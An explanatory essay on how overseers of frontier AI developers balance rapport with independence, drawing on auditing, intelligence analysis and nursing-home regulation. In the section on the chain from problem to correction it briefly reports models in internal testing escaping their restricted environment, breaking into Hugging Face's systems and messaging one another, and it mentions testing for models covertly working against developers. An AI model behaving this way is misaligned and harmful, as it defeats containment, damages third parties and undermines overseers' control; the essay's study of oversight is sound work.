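# Rapport and Independence in the Oversight of AI Developers

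## Who oversees AI development and what independence means

Overseeing AI developers means checking what the companies that build advanced AI systems do and objecting when their conduct falls short. Most of the debate concerns "frontier" developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. Much of the information an outsider would need to judge such a company is secret, partly for good reason. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentions information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. The public therefore relies on people who have access to more of this information.

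An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check a developer's conduct and object when necessary, whether or not the developer employs them. Overseers need good relations with the company because its employees control much of what overseers learn and its managers decide whether to listen to them. They also need enough distance to judge soundly what they see and to say what they conclude. Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have faced the conflict between these needs for decades.

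### The kinds of overseer

In-house safety staff work to find and reduce the risks of their company's models. The company hires them, pays them and can dismiss them. An employee paid partly in shares loses money by persuading the company to delay a profitable product. But in-house staff usually see more than any other overseer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the access of employees who assess risk, or of senior researchers on alignment (making models behave as intended), as the standard for what outside assessors should get.

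Board-level bodies, which sit above the staff, include the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions.

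The committee still depends on the company it oversees for money and information. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the corporation to supply the nonprofit's resources and personnel. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff for oversight. The coalition reported in September 2026 that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Christiano, who joined the committee that month, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

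Outside evaluators work for organisations other than the developer, such as the nonprofits METR and Transluce. The developer invites them, so in practice it appoints them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the individual evaluators for a six-week review that starts in December 2026, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Evaluators can also raise money elsewhere. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured around $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

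These evaluators' access varies widely. Charnock and colleagues note that most have tested a model through an external interface, with no view of the developer's live internal systems. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had more access, through internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents, can see still more. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to host such people. Even so, Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

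Companies neither appoint nor pay the government examiners who oversee them, but the examiners' access depends on their legal powers and the company's cooperation. US law provides for on-site examination of banks and nuclear plants. Some government testing of AI models has relied on cooperation. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which developers report on their own practices, describes work "in collaboration with" assessors including the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. Legislators can also require an outside check but let the company hire the checker. An Illinois law that Charnock and colleagues cite requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance.

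An ombudsperson is a neutral person outside the ordinary chain of command who is designated to receive concerns, often in confidence. The organisation usually appoints and pays the ombudsperson, who mainly learns what people choose to report. A staff hotline only partly resembles this role. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024, but reports of possible violations go to its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, which answer to the company. OpenAI later made AI safety concerns a separate category in its policy. AIWI, a whistleblower group, found that subject experts, senior leaders and possibly the board committee would review these concerns, but it could not tell whether the experts came from inside or outside the company.

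### Rapport, access, challenge and independence

Rapport is a working relationship of trust and goodwill between an overseer and the people overseen. Access covers what an overseer may see, such as systems and documents, and whom they may talk to, such as staff and decision-makers. Goodwill often leads to access, but a contract or statute can secure access without it, and a well-liked evaluator may still have no right to read the logs. A challenge is an overseer's stated objection to a decision or claim, made to someone who can act on it.

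The most useful definitions of independence come from accounting. The IESBA, the board that sets international ethics standards for accountants, divides independence into two parts. The first is independence of mind, also known as independence in fact, which means that the accountant can reach and express a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. An overseer of AI developers has this kind of independence if the developer's wishes do not influence its judgement.

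The second part, independence in appearance, is the absence of ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the overseer's judgement. IESBA calls this outsider a "reasonable and informed third party", who need not be an accountant but has enough knowledge and experience to evaluate the accountant's conclusions impartially. This person weighs all the facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. An overseer therefore cannot pass the test through good public relations alone, and ill-informed suspicion is not enough to fail it.

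An overseer can have one kind of independence without the other. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer might still write an accurate and damning report, and one with no ties might defer to impressive engineers. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so rules mostly address ties. Anthropic describes independent evaluators as people who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, is more detailed. Its signatories ask for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such a company, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings.

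Whether the forum's own members look independent is in dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that shared funders and a revolving door of staff tie many of them to the industry. If the ties are that close, an informed outsider has some reason to doubt the members' independence. However, funding and career histories alone cannot show that anyone's judgement was compromised.

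### Five threats to independence

IESBA sorts the things that endanger an accountant's objectivity into five categories. The definitions below follow the code, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest inappropriately influences judgement. An evaluator reviews a developer while hoping for a job there.
- Self-review: the reviewer fails to evaluate properly some earlier work, their own or their organisation's, on which the present judgement relies. A safety team builds a monitoring system and then reports on how well it works.
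- Advocacy: the reviewer promotes the organisation's position to the point of losing objectivity. A safety researcher defends a model's release to journalists and then assesses complaints about it.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic or too accepting. An evaluator lets a vague answer pass because it came from a friend.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively. An evaluator drops a finding for fear of a lawsuit.

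Some real arrangements come close to these. CIO Dive reported that when OpenAI first formed its safety committee in May 2024, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. This was self-review, since they would be evaluating safeguards that they ran. By 2026, only part-time board members sat on the committee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges gives this familiarity as one reason for concluding that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. Because METR disclosed the ties, outsiders can at least weigh them for themselves.

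One relationship can threaten independence in several ways at once. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is starting a four-month assessment inside OpenAI with a team of six. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the project as building on earlier work in which the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing such behaviour. This history gives Apollo expertise that a newcomer would lack. It may also create familiarity, and if the new assessment relies on the old results, Apollo will partly be reviewing its own work.

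IESBA requires accountants to identify each threat and decide whether an informed third party would consider its level acceptable. If not, they must remove the cause, apply safeguards that reduce the threat, or decline the work. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter ask for similar safeguards against self-interest, through the rule on contingent rewards, and against intimidation, through protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter gives less attention to familiarity. It includes a general call to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but none of its five conditions mentions friendships or how long an evaluator may stay. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has gaps concerning friends and family, pending job offers and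 the hope of future access.

### The chain from problem to correction

An overseer could keep most of these threats low by staying away from the company, at the price of missing what goes on there. It helps to break the work into steps. An overseer gets a problem corrected only if four things happen in turn. The overseer sees the problem, with probability *s*. Having seen it, the overseer judges it serious, with probability *j*. Having judged it serious, the overseer says so plainly to someone who can act, with probability *v*. Finally, that person acts on the challenge, with probability *a*. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the chance of correction is the product:

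chance of correction = *s* × *j* × *v* × *a*

Any of the four steps can fail, and an incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the first two. Models in internal testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testers of a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. For those testers, *s* was close to zero. OpenAI's own staff did see warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that separate agents were messaging one another but did not grasp the significance, and in late June responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". They failed at *j*, though that account does not show that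 loyalty to the company caused the failure.

The later steps depend more on the terms of the overseer's work. Transluce has editorial control over its published report on OpenAI, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Those limits lower *v* towards the public, but the board committee, which can delay a release, will get the full text. As for *a*, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

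The figures in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the steps combine.

| Overseer | *s* | *j* | *v* | *a* | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.097 |
| Close, without protections | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Close, with protections | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.307 |
| Close, without protections, weaker judgement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.096 |

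The distant overseer judges well and speaks freely but sees little, and managers pay less attention to someone they don't know. The resulting chance is about 0.10. The close overseer sees far more, and managers listen more. Sympathy lowers this overseer's *j* and the wish to stay on good terms lowers *v*, but the chance still rises to 0.14. Protections such as secure funding and a direct line to the board might restore much of the lost judgement and candour, which would raise the chance to 0.31, roughly three times the distant overseer's.

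The advantage of the unprotected close overseer is fragile. In these figures, closeness raises *s* × *a* from 0.12 to 0.48, a factor of four, so the close overseer does better only while *j* × *v* stays above a quarter of the distant overseer's 0.81, or just over 0.20. The close overseer's *j* × *v* starts at 0.30. If *j* drops from 0.6 to 0.4, *j* × *v* falls to 0.20, and the chance of correction ends up just below the distant overseer's. The formula does not fully measure an overseer's worth, because it leaves out false alarms and the problems that oversight prevents.

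Closeness can thus help or harm oversight. The net effect depends on how much more a close overseer sees and gets done, and on how much closeness weakens judgement and candour, both of which have to be measured.

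## What good relations with decision-makers bring

The case for closeness is that it helps with the first and last steps of the chain, which are seeing problems (*s*) and getting managers to act on them (*a*). Most of the evidence comes from older fields, mainly intelligence work and nursing home inspection.

### What an overseer learns from people

Documents mostly show how a company intends to work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, its policy for keeping serious risks acceptable. Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements are easy to supply and create few security risks, but a reviewer who sees nothing else may not notice that staff have drifted from the official procedure. Internal reports and approval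 emails show more, but not the habits that nobody has written down. To learn those, the reviewer has to interview staff, sit in on meetings, watch someone carry out a task from start to finish, and talk with people informally.

A contract that guarantees interviews can't make anyone volunteer information. Suppose an evaluator asks whether a monitoring system covers every action by a company's internal AI agents, and an engineer truthfully answers yes. An engineer who wanted to help might add that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, so the evaluator would know what to ask next.

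Someone who talks to the team every day may also hear of a plan or a worry weeks before anyone decides it deserves a report. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who work on site to find it easier to follow up surprises, because they know the context and can speak to staff at once. They also expect evaluators who already know a developer's systems to analyse incidents faster. These forecasts are plausible, but only a few short assessments had taken place when they wrote.

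Homewood and colleagues note from research outside AI that employees may even tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. One likely reason is that an outsider doesn't set their pay and can raise a matter with the board without naming them. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that staff and managers may be more open if the company keeps the whole review confidential. The public then learns nothing from the review, so the gain in *s* comes with a loss of *v* towards the public.

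### Influence before a decision is fixed

An overseer who objects a month before a launch is asking managers only to change a plan, whereas after the launch they would have to reverse a public decision.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the launch of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a malicious user, so its own staff retrained it to be as harmful as they could make it. Over several weeks, outside assessors examined the method and results and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Assessors who saw only a finished report could not have improved the test. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and changing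 a test's method is a small concession for a developer. The example does not show whether the same assessors could have delayed the release.

Psychologists measure this kind of influence in experiments on advice-taking. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

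weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Experiments on advice-taking measure how far people move towards an adviser's estimate. Someone who puts a risk at 10%, hears 50% from an adviser and settles on 20% has moved 10 of the 40 points between them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Participants usually give their own first estimate more weight than the adviser's, and they tend to move further towards advisers they trust. An overseer whom managers barely know should therefore expect them to discount even a good argument. But the weight doesn't measure accuracy, and a trusted adviser who is wrong can move people just as far. Participants also lose little by accepting advice, whereas a manager who accepts a warning may have to delay a product.

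### The dispute among intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have argued since the 1940s about how closely they should work with the officials who use their analysis. Sherman Kent, a historian who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, warned in a 1949 book against getting too close. He had resigned from the US State Department after the Second World War, when it split its research staff among its policy bureaus and put them directly under the officials in charge.

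According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought that officials who command analysts will set them trivial questions or use them as extra hands on operations. He believed good administration could at least partly cure these problems, but he saw no cure for analysts' tendency to slant their conclusions towards what the boss hopes or fears. He therefore wanted analysts to have their own organisation, and to use every available means to find out what policymakers needed to know. In 1949 he considered too much distance from policymakers a greater danger than too little, although he is often remembered as the advocate of distance.

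Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of the CIA's predecessor, attacked the book in a review the same year. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read out. A forecast that General de Gaulle would take power in six months was of little use to an American leader, so Kendall wanted analysts to identify the factors that would decide the outcome and explain how outsiders could influence them. He also thought it self-defeating to keep analysts away from domestic politics, since the leaders they advised could not ignore it.

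Davis found too little evidence to conclude that Kent and Kendall ever held a real debate. Kent even thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript. Both thought analysts needed guidance from policymakers, but they disagreed about what analysts would have to offer to get it.

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, adopted much of Kendall's argument. He had worked on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, and observed that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for US policy. Many analysts resisted, and Davis, then teaching a course for experienced CIA analysts, heard his students cite Kent against Gates.

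The CIA's history partly supports the fear of irrelevance. Under President Eisenhower, regular meetings of the National Security Council gave analysts a fixed place in decisions, and for part of the 1950s the CIA's head of analysis shared a car to work with the State Department's head of policy planning. Kennedy worked more informally, and analysis often arrived too late. The CIA's move from central Washington to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s added to the distance. By Davis's account, analysts grew more self-satisfied, and many assumed that good work would get attention without guidance from policymakers. In the 1970s, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger increasingly bypassed the analysts. Davis's account is an insider's history, and it cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of Nixon's and Kissinger's hostility to the CIA.

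Kent came to worry more about closeness. He warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth". But in lectures in the early 1970s he described failures caused by distance as well as by closeness. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) reports that he blamed distance for the failure of many warnings. He considered a warning complete only when the policymaker had heard it, believed it and acted on it, at least by calling colleagues together to discuss the threat.

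Kent explained why it was so hard for analysts to get officials to believe them. Analysts dread missing a disaster, so they warn too often, and officials know this. Officials also have full-time jobs, and even a minor crisis in a small country could occupy a hundred of them. Each false alarm reduces the analyst's credibility, but an analyst who then keeps quiet and misses something important may lose it for good. Kent's main remedy was more conversation between analysts and officials.

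He blamed closeness for a different failure, in which analysts and policymakers shared an assumption that neither tested. In September 1962 a US intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The United States discovered the missiles there the following month. Kent later asked the government's four leading advisers on Soviet affairs what they had thought at the time, and all four said they had believed the estimate. The analysts had their own organisation, as Kent had recommended, but they still shared the officials' error.

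Richard Betts, a political scientist, described a trade-off in his essay *Politicization of Intelligence: Costs and Benefits* (2003). Policymakers may not read analysis that ignores their concerns, but analysts who follow those concerns closely may slant their work to suit policymakers' wishes. Betts thought the second danger was real, and according to War on the Rocks, he called 2002 and 2003, the period of the disputed claims about Iraq's weapons, the low point in the history of US intelligence.

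James Steinberg, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that most policymakers accept bad news if it is reliable and timely. In *The Policymaker's Perspective*, he says they resent analysts who list only the obstacles to a policy and never the opportunities. Policymakers have an interest in describing themselves this way, but Kendall makes a similar complaint.

On this evidence, analysts work best when they have a separate employer and talk often with policymakers. Overseers of AI developers have a harder task, however. An intelligence analyst's bad news is usually about a foreign government that the policymaker also wants to outwit, whereas an overseer's is about the product of the manager who hears it, and perhaps that manager's own mistakes. A manager who trusts the overseer may listen, but has more reason than a policymaker to reject the bad news.

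### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Business inspectors routinely face this harder task. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts by treating a firm as trustworthy and trying to persuade it to comply. If the firm abuses that trust, the regulator imposes increasingly severe sanctions, up to revoking its licence. If the firm improves, the regulator eases off.

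Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, gives practical reasons for starting with persuasion. Managers often break rules that they have misunderstood or forgotten, and an inspector can deal with that by explaining the rule, giving a reminder or writing a polite letter. Punishment also has limits. If a type of fraud earns $10 million on average and the authorities catch one case in a hundred, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a purely calculating firm. A fine that large might bankrupt the firm and put its workers out of work.

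Overseers who rely on persuasion still need a threat in reserve. Braithwaite cites Chester Bowles, who concluded from his work on US price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if they saw a credible threat to the dishonest 5%.

Braithwaite's most striking example of persuasion is a campaign against tying nursing-home residents to beds and chairs. In 1988, American homes restrained more than 41% of their residents. The law had always forbidden inappropriate restraint, but homes met the paperwork requirements by paying compliant doctors to sign orders. Then some homes showed that they could manage without restraints, and regulators and campaigners held them up as models. Inspectors began asking managers why they tied up more residents than a nearby home did. In several states the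 share of residents restrained halved during 1990 and 1991, although penalties had not increased and may have fallen. Persuasion may not explain the whole decline, because many managers wrongly believed that a newly implemented law required it.

A group of studies of Australian nursing homes tested the effect of the inspector's manner more directly. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) describes a sample of 410 homes in large cities in four states. Government teams inspected the homes between 1988 and 1990, and the researchers interviewed the director of nursing at each. The data were unusually good. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports a 96% response rate for the interviews. The researchers also hired an inspector to rate homes independently during official visits, and the reliability scores for the two sets of ratings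 ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite divided inspection teams into three groups by their attitudes towards homes that broke the rules, then compared each home's compliance when it was inspected with its compliance afterwards.

| Attitude of the inspection team | Later compliance |
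|---|---|
| Disapproves of the violation, but respects the people and is ready to forgive them | Improved significantly |
| Tolerant and understanding | Between the other two groups |
| Disapproves and treats the people as bad | Fell by about as much as it improved in the first group |

Respectful disapproval thus did better than leniency, which suggests that an overseer does not need to hold back criticism to keep a company's cooperation. Respectful disapproval had a stronger effect where the home and the inspection team depended on each other, and no effect where they had no link. So an overseer whom the staff have never met might gain little from being respectful.

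The researchers could not assign teams to homes at random, which is an important weakness because teams with different attitudes may have visited different kinds of home. Friendly inspectors may also have given generous marks at the second visit. But the independent ratings make large distortions less likely, and generosity would not explain why the tolerant teams' homes did worse than those of the disapproving but respectful teams.

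Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that compliance improved more in homes whose managers felt that inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of sliding into poor care, so some of the trust may have resulted from good management. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, examined fear of punishment in the same 410 homes. Directors who thought inspectors were sure to detect violations ran somewhat more compliant homes, but the expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Inspectors had only a narrow range of penalties, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of severe ones. Still, it suggests that an overseer who plainly sees what is going on can improve behaviour without punishing anyone.

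Later research on respectful disapproval has had mixed results. Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, called the nursing-home study probably the strongest support for the theory so far. In a telephone survey he reviews, adults who had experienced hostile disapproval expected to commit more offences, but those who had experienced respectful disapproval did not expect to commit fewer. In a study of teenagers, the apparent benefit of a respectful parental style disappeared once the researcher controlled for how close parent and child were. These studies concern individuals rather than organisations, and relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour. The harm from hostility looks better established than the benefit of respect, some of which may be due to closeness.

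An evaluator invited in by an AI company can persuade it but usually can't impose sanctions. In responsive regulation, a company that ignores the regulator's polite letter knows that sanctions can follow. An embedded evaluator needs the backing of someone else who can act if persuasion fails, such as a board committee that can delay a release or a government with legal powers. Without that backing, the 75% of firms in Bowles's estimate have less reason to listen to the evaluator.

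### Where the benefits run out

Influence can also tempt an overseer to save it for later. Suppose that objecting to a problem today would avert harm *h* with probability *a*, but would annoy managers and lower the chance that they heed later warnings by *d*. If the overseer expects later problems to cause total harm *H*, silence looks better whenever

*d* × *H* > *a* × *h*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 0.6, *h* is 1, *d* is 0.1 and *H* is 10. Objecting then averts an expected harm of 0.6 now and adds an expected harm of 1.0 later, so the overseer stays quiet. But a larger problem may always lie ahead, so the same calculation can favour silence month after month, and the overseer may keep their influence without ever using it.

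The result depends heavily on *d*, which overseers may overestimate. In the Australian homes, disapproval from respectful inspectors who had a relationship with the home was associated with better compliance later. Kent's account suggests that false alarms do more damage. He also warned that analysts who try too hard to gain influence come to seem like "just another policy voice". An overseer therefore has more to gain from checking the evidence for a challenge than from making fewer challenges to avoid conflict.

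Friendly relations also do little to address some of the reasons staff hold back. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may fear retaliation from colleagues or managers, or think that speaking up will change nothing. A trusted reviewer with a record of getting problems fixed can ease these worries. But an employee may also want to protect a high salary or fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. The company has legal reasons for caution too, because a review showing that it knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly could help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues also cite a study in which groups became dishonest when their members shared a reward. For AI developers' staff, a successful launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

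Their proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell the reviewer. Most of these require the company to act, and a reviewer can't replace them by being likeable. The evidence on self-censorship comes from other settings, so it does not show how often staff at AI companies hold things back.

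Staff who know that a reviewer reads their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, as Homewood and colleagues warn. Similarly, a team could welcome an evaluator to its weekly meeting but settle awkward questions in private beforehand. The evaluator would then have more access and more confidence in what they know, but perhaps a less accurate picture. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing what people say with records they cannot easily avoid creating, such as system logs and release approvals. If a risky step was approved but nobody can produce a record of the discussion, the evaluator should ask where that discussion took place.

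## How closeness changes an overseer's judgement

An evaluator with a complete set of records still has to decide what they mean. This judgement is the second step of the chain, *j*, and the most detailed account of how a relationship can distort it comes from research on auditors.

### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), thought that unconscious bias did far more damage than corrupt auditors, though they accepted that corrupt auditors exist. In the process they called "moral seduction", pressure to slant a conclusion builds up so gradually that most professionals never notice it. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many people had instead assumed that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knowingly approved false accounts.

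Closeness first affects how an overseer reads ambiguous evidence. Accounting rules often allow several treatments of the same transaction, and an auditor who wants the client to pass looks for a reading that permits it. People tend to notice evidence for the conclusion they want and to examine contrary evidence more harshly, which can feel like rigour. Moore and colleagues cite research in which even a superficial tie to one side of a dispute made people read unclear facts in that side's favour. Other experiments found that people accept a self-serving proposal from someone else more readily than they make one themselves, and auditors usually approve or reject accounts that someone else has prepared.

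Small concessions then accumulate. In the article's example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together.

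The same thing could happen to an evaluator of AI. Suppose a developer promises to monitor 95% of what its internal AI agents do, and the evaluator accepts 90% because a new system is on its way. If each later review treats the last accepted figure as normal and allows a further drop of five points, coverage falls to 75% after three more reviews. The evaluator would probably have rejected 75% at the start.

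At each stage, an auditor who objects will immediately disappoint people they work with every day, while staying silent may never have bad consequences. Meanwhile the auditor feels honest. In 2000 Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have believed it, but his belief doesn't show that the bias was absent, because people can be biased without noticing it.

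Economists had usually modelled bias as a deliberate choice. On that view an auditor misreports when the gain from pleasing the client exceeds the expected punishment:

*g* > *p* × *F*

Here *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of getting caught and *F* the penalty. The remedy is to raise *p* with more inspections, or *F* with larger fines or prison sentences. It also makes sense to look for proof of intent, as the SEC's commissioners did in 2000 when they searched for an email or memo that would show an auditor knowingly giving way. If auditors believe their own slanted conclusions, they never make this calculation, and no such memo exists.

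The remedy for moral seduction is to remove auditors' reasons to prefer one answer. Moore and colleagues would bar everyone on an audit from taking a job with the client, and have auditors make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. They would also change who hires the auditor and for how long, which later sections examine. Another remedy is to make auditors answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot guess, because people then reason more self-critically. When people know what the person they answer to wants, they tend to drift towards it. Arthur Andersen had an internal group that enforced professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

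### Experiments on affiliation

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a partisan role aside when they want to. Their first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The difference is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

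The auditors had reason to watch for bias in their own judgement. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But only the group working for the investor had to advise on whether to invest. That task could justify extra caution, so the result may overstate the bias.

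If the effect is all bias, it reduces the share of doubtful accounts that auditors reject from 79% to 71%, or by about a tenth. In the invented figures used earlier, closeness quadrupled the chance that an overseer would both see a problem and get managers to act, so a loss of this size would cancel little of the gain. But years of real dealings with a client could do much more harm than one imagined assignment.

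The second experiment offered people money to be impartial. The researchers put 112 students and members of the public in groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same information. The buyer and seller each valued the company, received advice from their agents in reports that both sides could read, and then negotiated. The researchers also told each agent to give them a private valuation and to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

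A third experiment, with another 112 participants, repeated the task but varied how well agents knew the people they worked for. Some agents never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. The table shows the agents' average answers in both experiments.

| Valuation, in $ million | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
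|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Public: most the buyer should pay | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Public: least the seller should accept | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Private, paid for accuracy | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| Public: most the buyer should pay | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Public: least the seller should accept | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Private, paid for accuracy | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

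The private answers distinguish between the two theories. An agent who knowingly exaggerates in public to help an employer should stop once accuracy is rewarded and the employer cannot see the answer, so the gap between the two sides' private valuations should almost vanish. But in the second experiment it was as large as the public gaps, and in the third it was still $5.2 million. Both private gaps exceed one standard deviation. The agents seem to have believed much of what they had said on their employers' behalf.

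The agents also misjudged their own bias. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their private valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. Asking evaluators whether a relationship has influenced them, or how confident they are, is therefore a poor check for bias.

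Moore and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the private gap. Agents gave their private answers after their public ones and may have wanted to look consistent to the researchers. Three dollars is also a weak reason to rethink a judgement. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals probably feel even more pressure to be consistent, and that people often adjust their beliefs to match what they have said in public.

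The experiments give less support to the idea that friendliness itself biases judgement. Neither the way the researchers paid agents nor a few minutes of conversation made a significant difference to private valuations. Agents who never met their employers leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for agents who did, but with only 56 agents the gap could easily be due to chance. The side an agent was on clearly did matter. An embedded evaluator whose job is to inform the public might therefore resist friendly conversation better than an employee whose job is to get a model released. Still, we cannot tell from a few minutes of small talk what months in the same office would do.

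### Social ties in real audits

Field studies cover the longer relationships that an experiment cannot create. In China, audit reports name the individual auditors who sign them, so researchers can look up where those auditors studied. *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared Chinese listed companies whose auditor and executives had attended the same university with companies that had no such tie. Connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial distress.

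Guan and colleagues also looked at signs of poor accounting, because a favourable opinion could be correct if an auditor who knows the executives understands the business better. Companies with connected auditors made more of the discretionary adjustments that managers can use to improve reported profits, and were more likely to correct their profits downwards later. Such corrections should have been rarer if the connected auditors had simply been better informed. These companies also paid higher audit fees.

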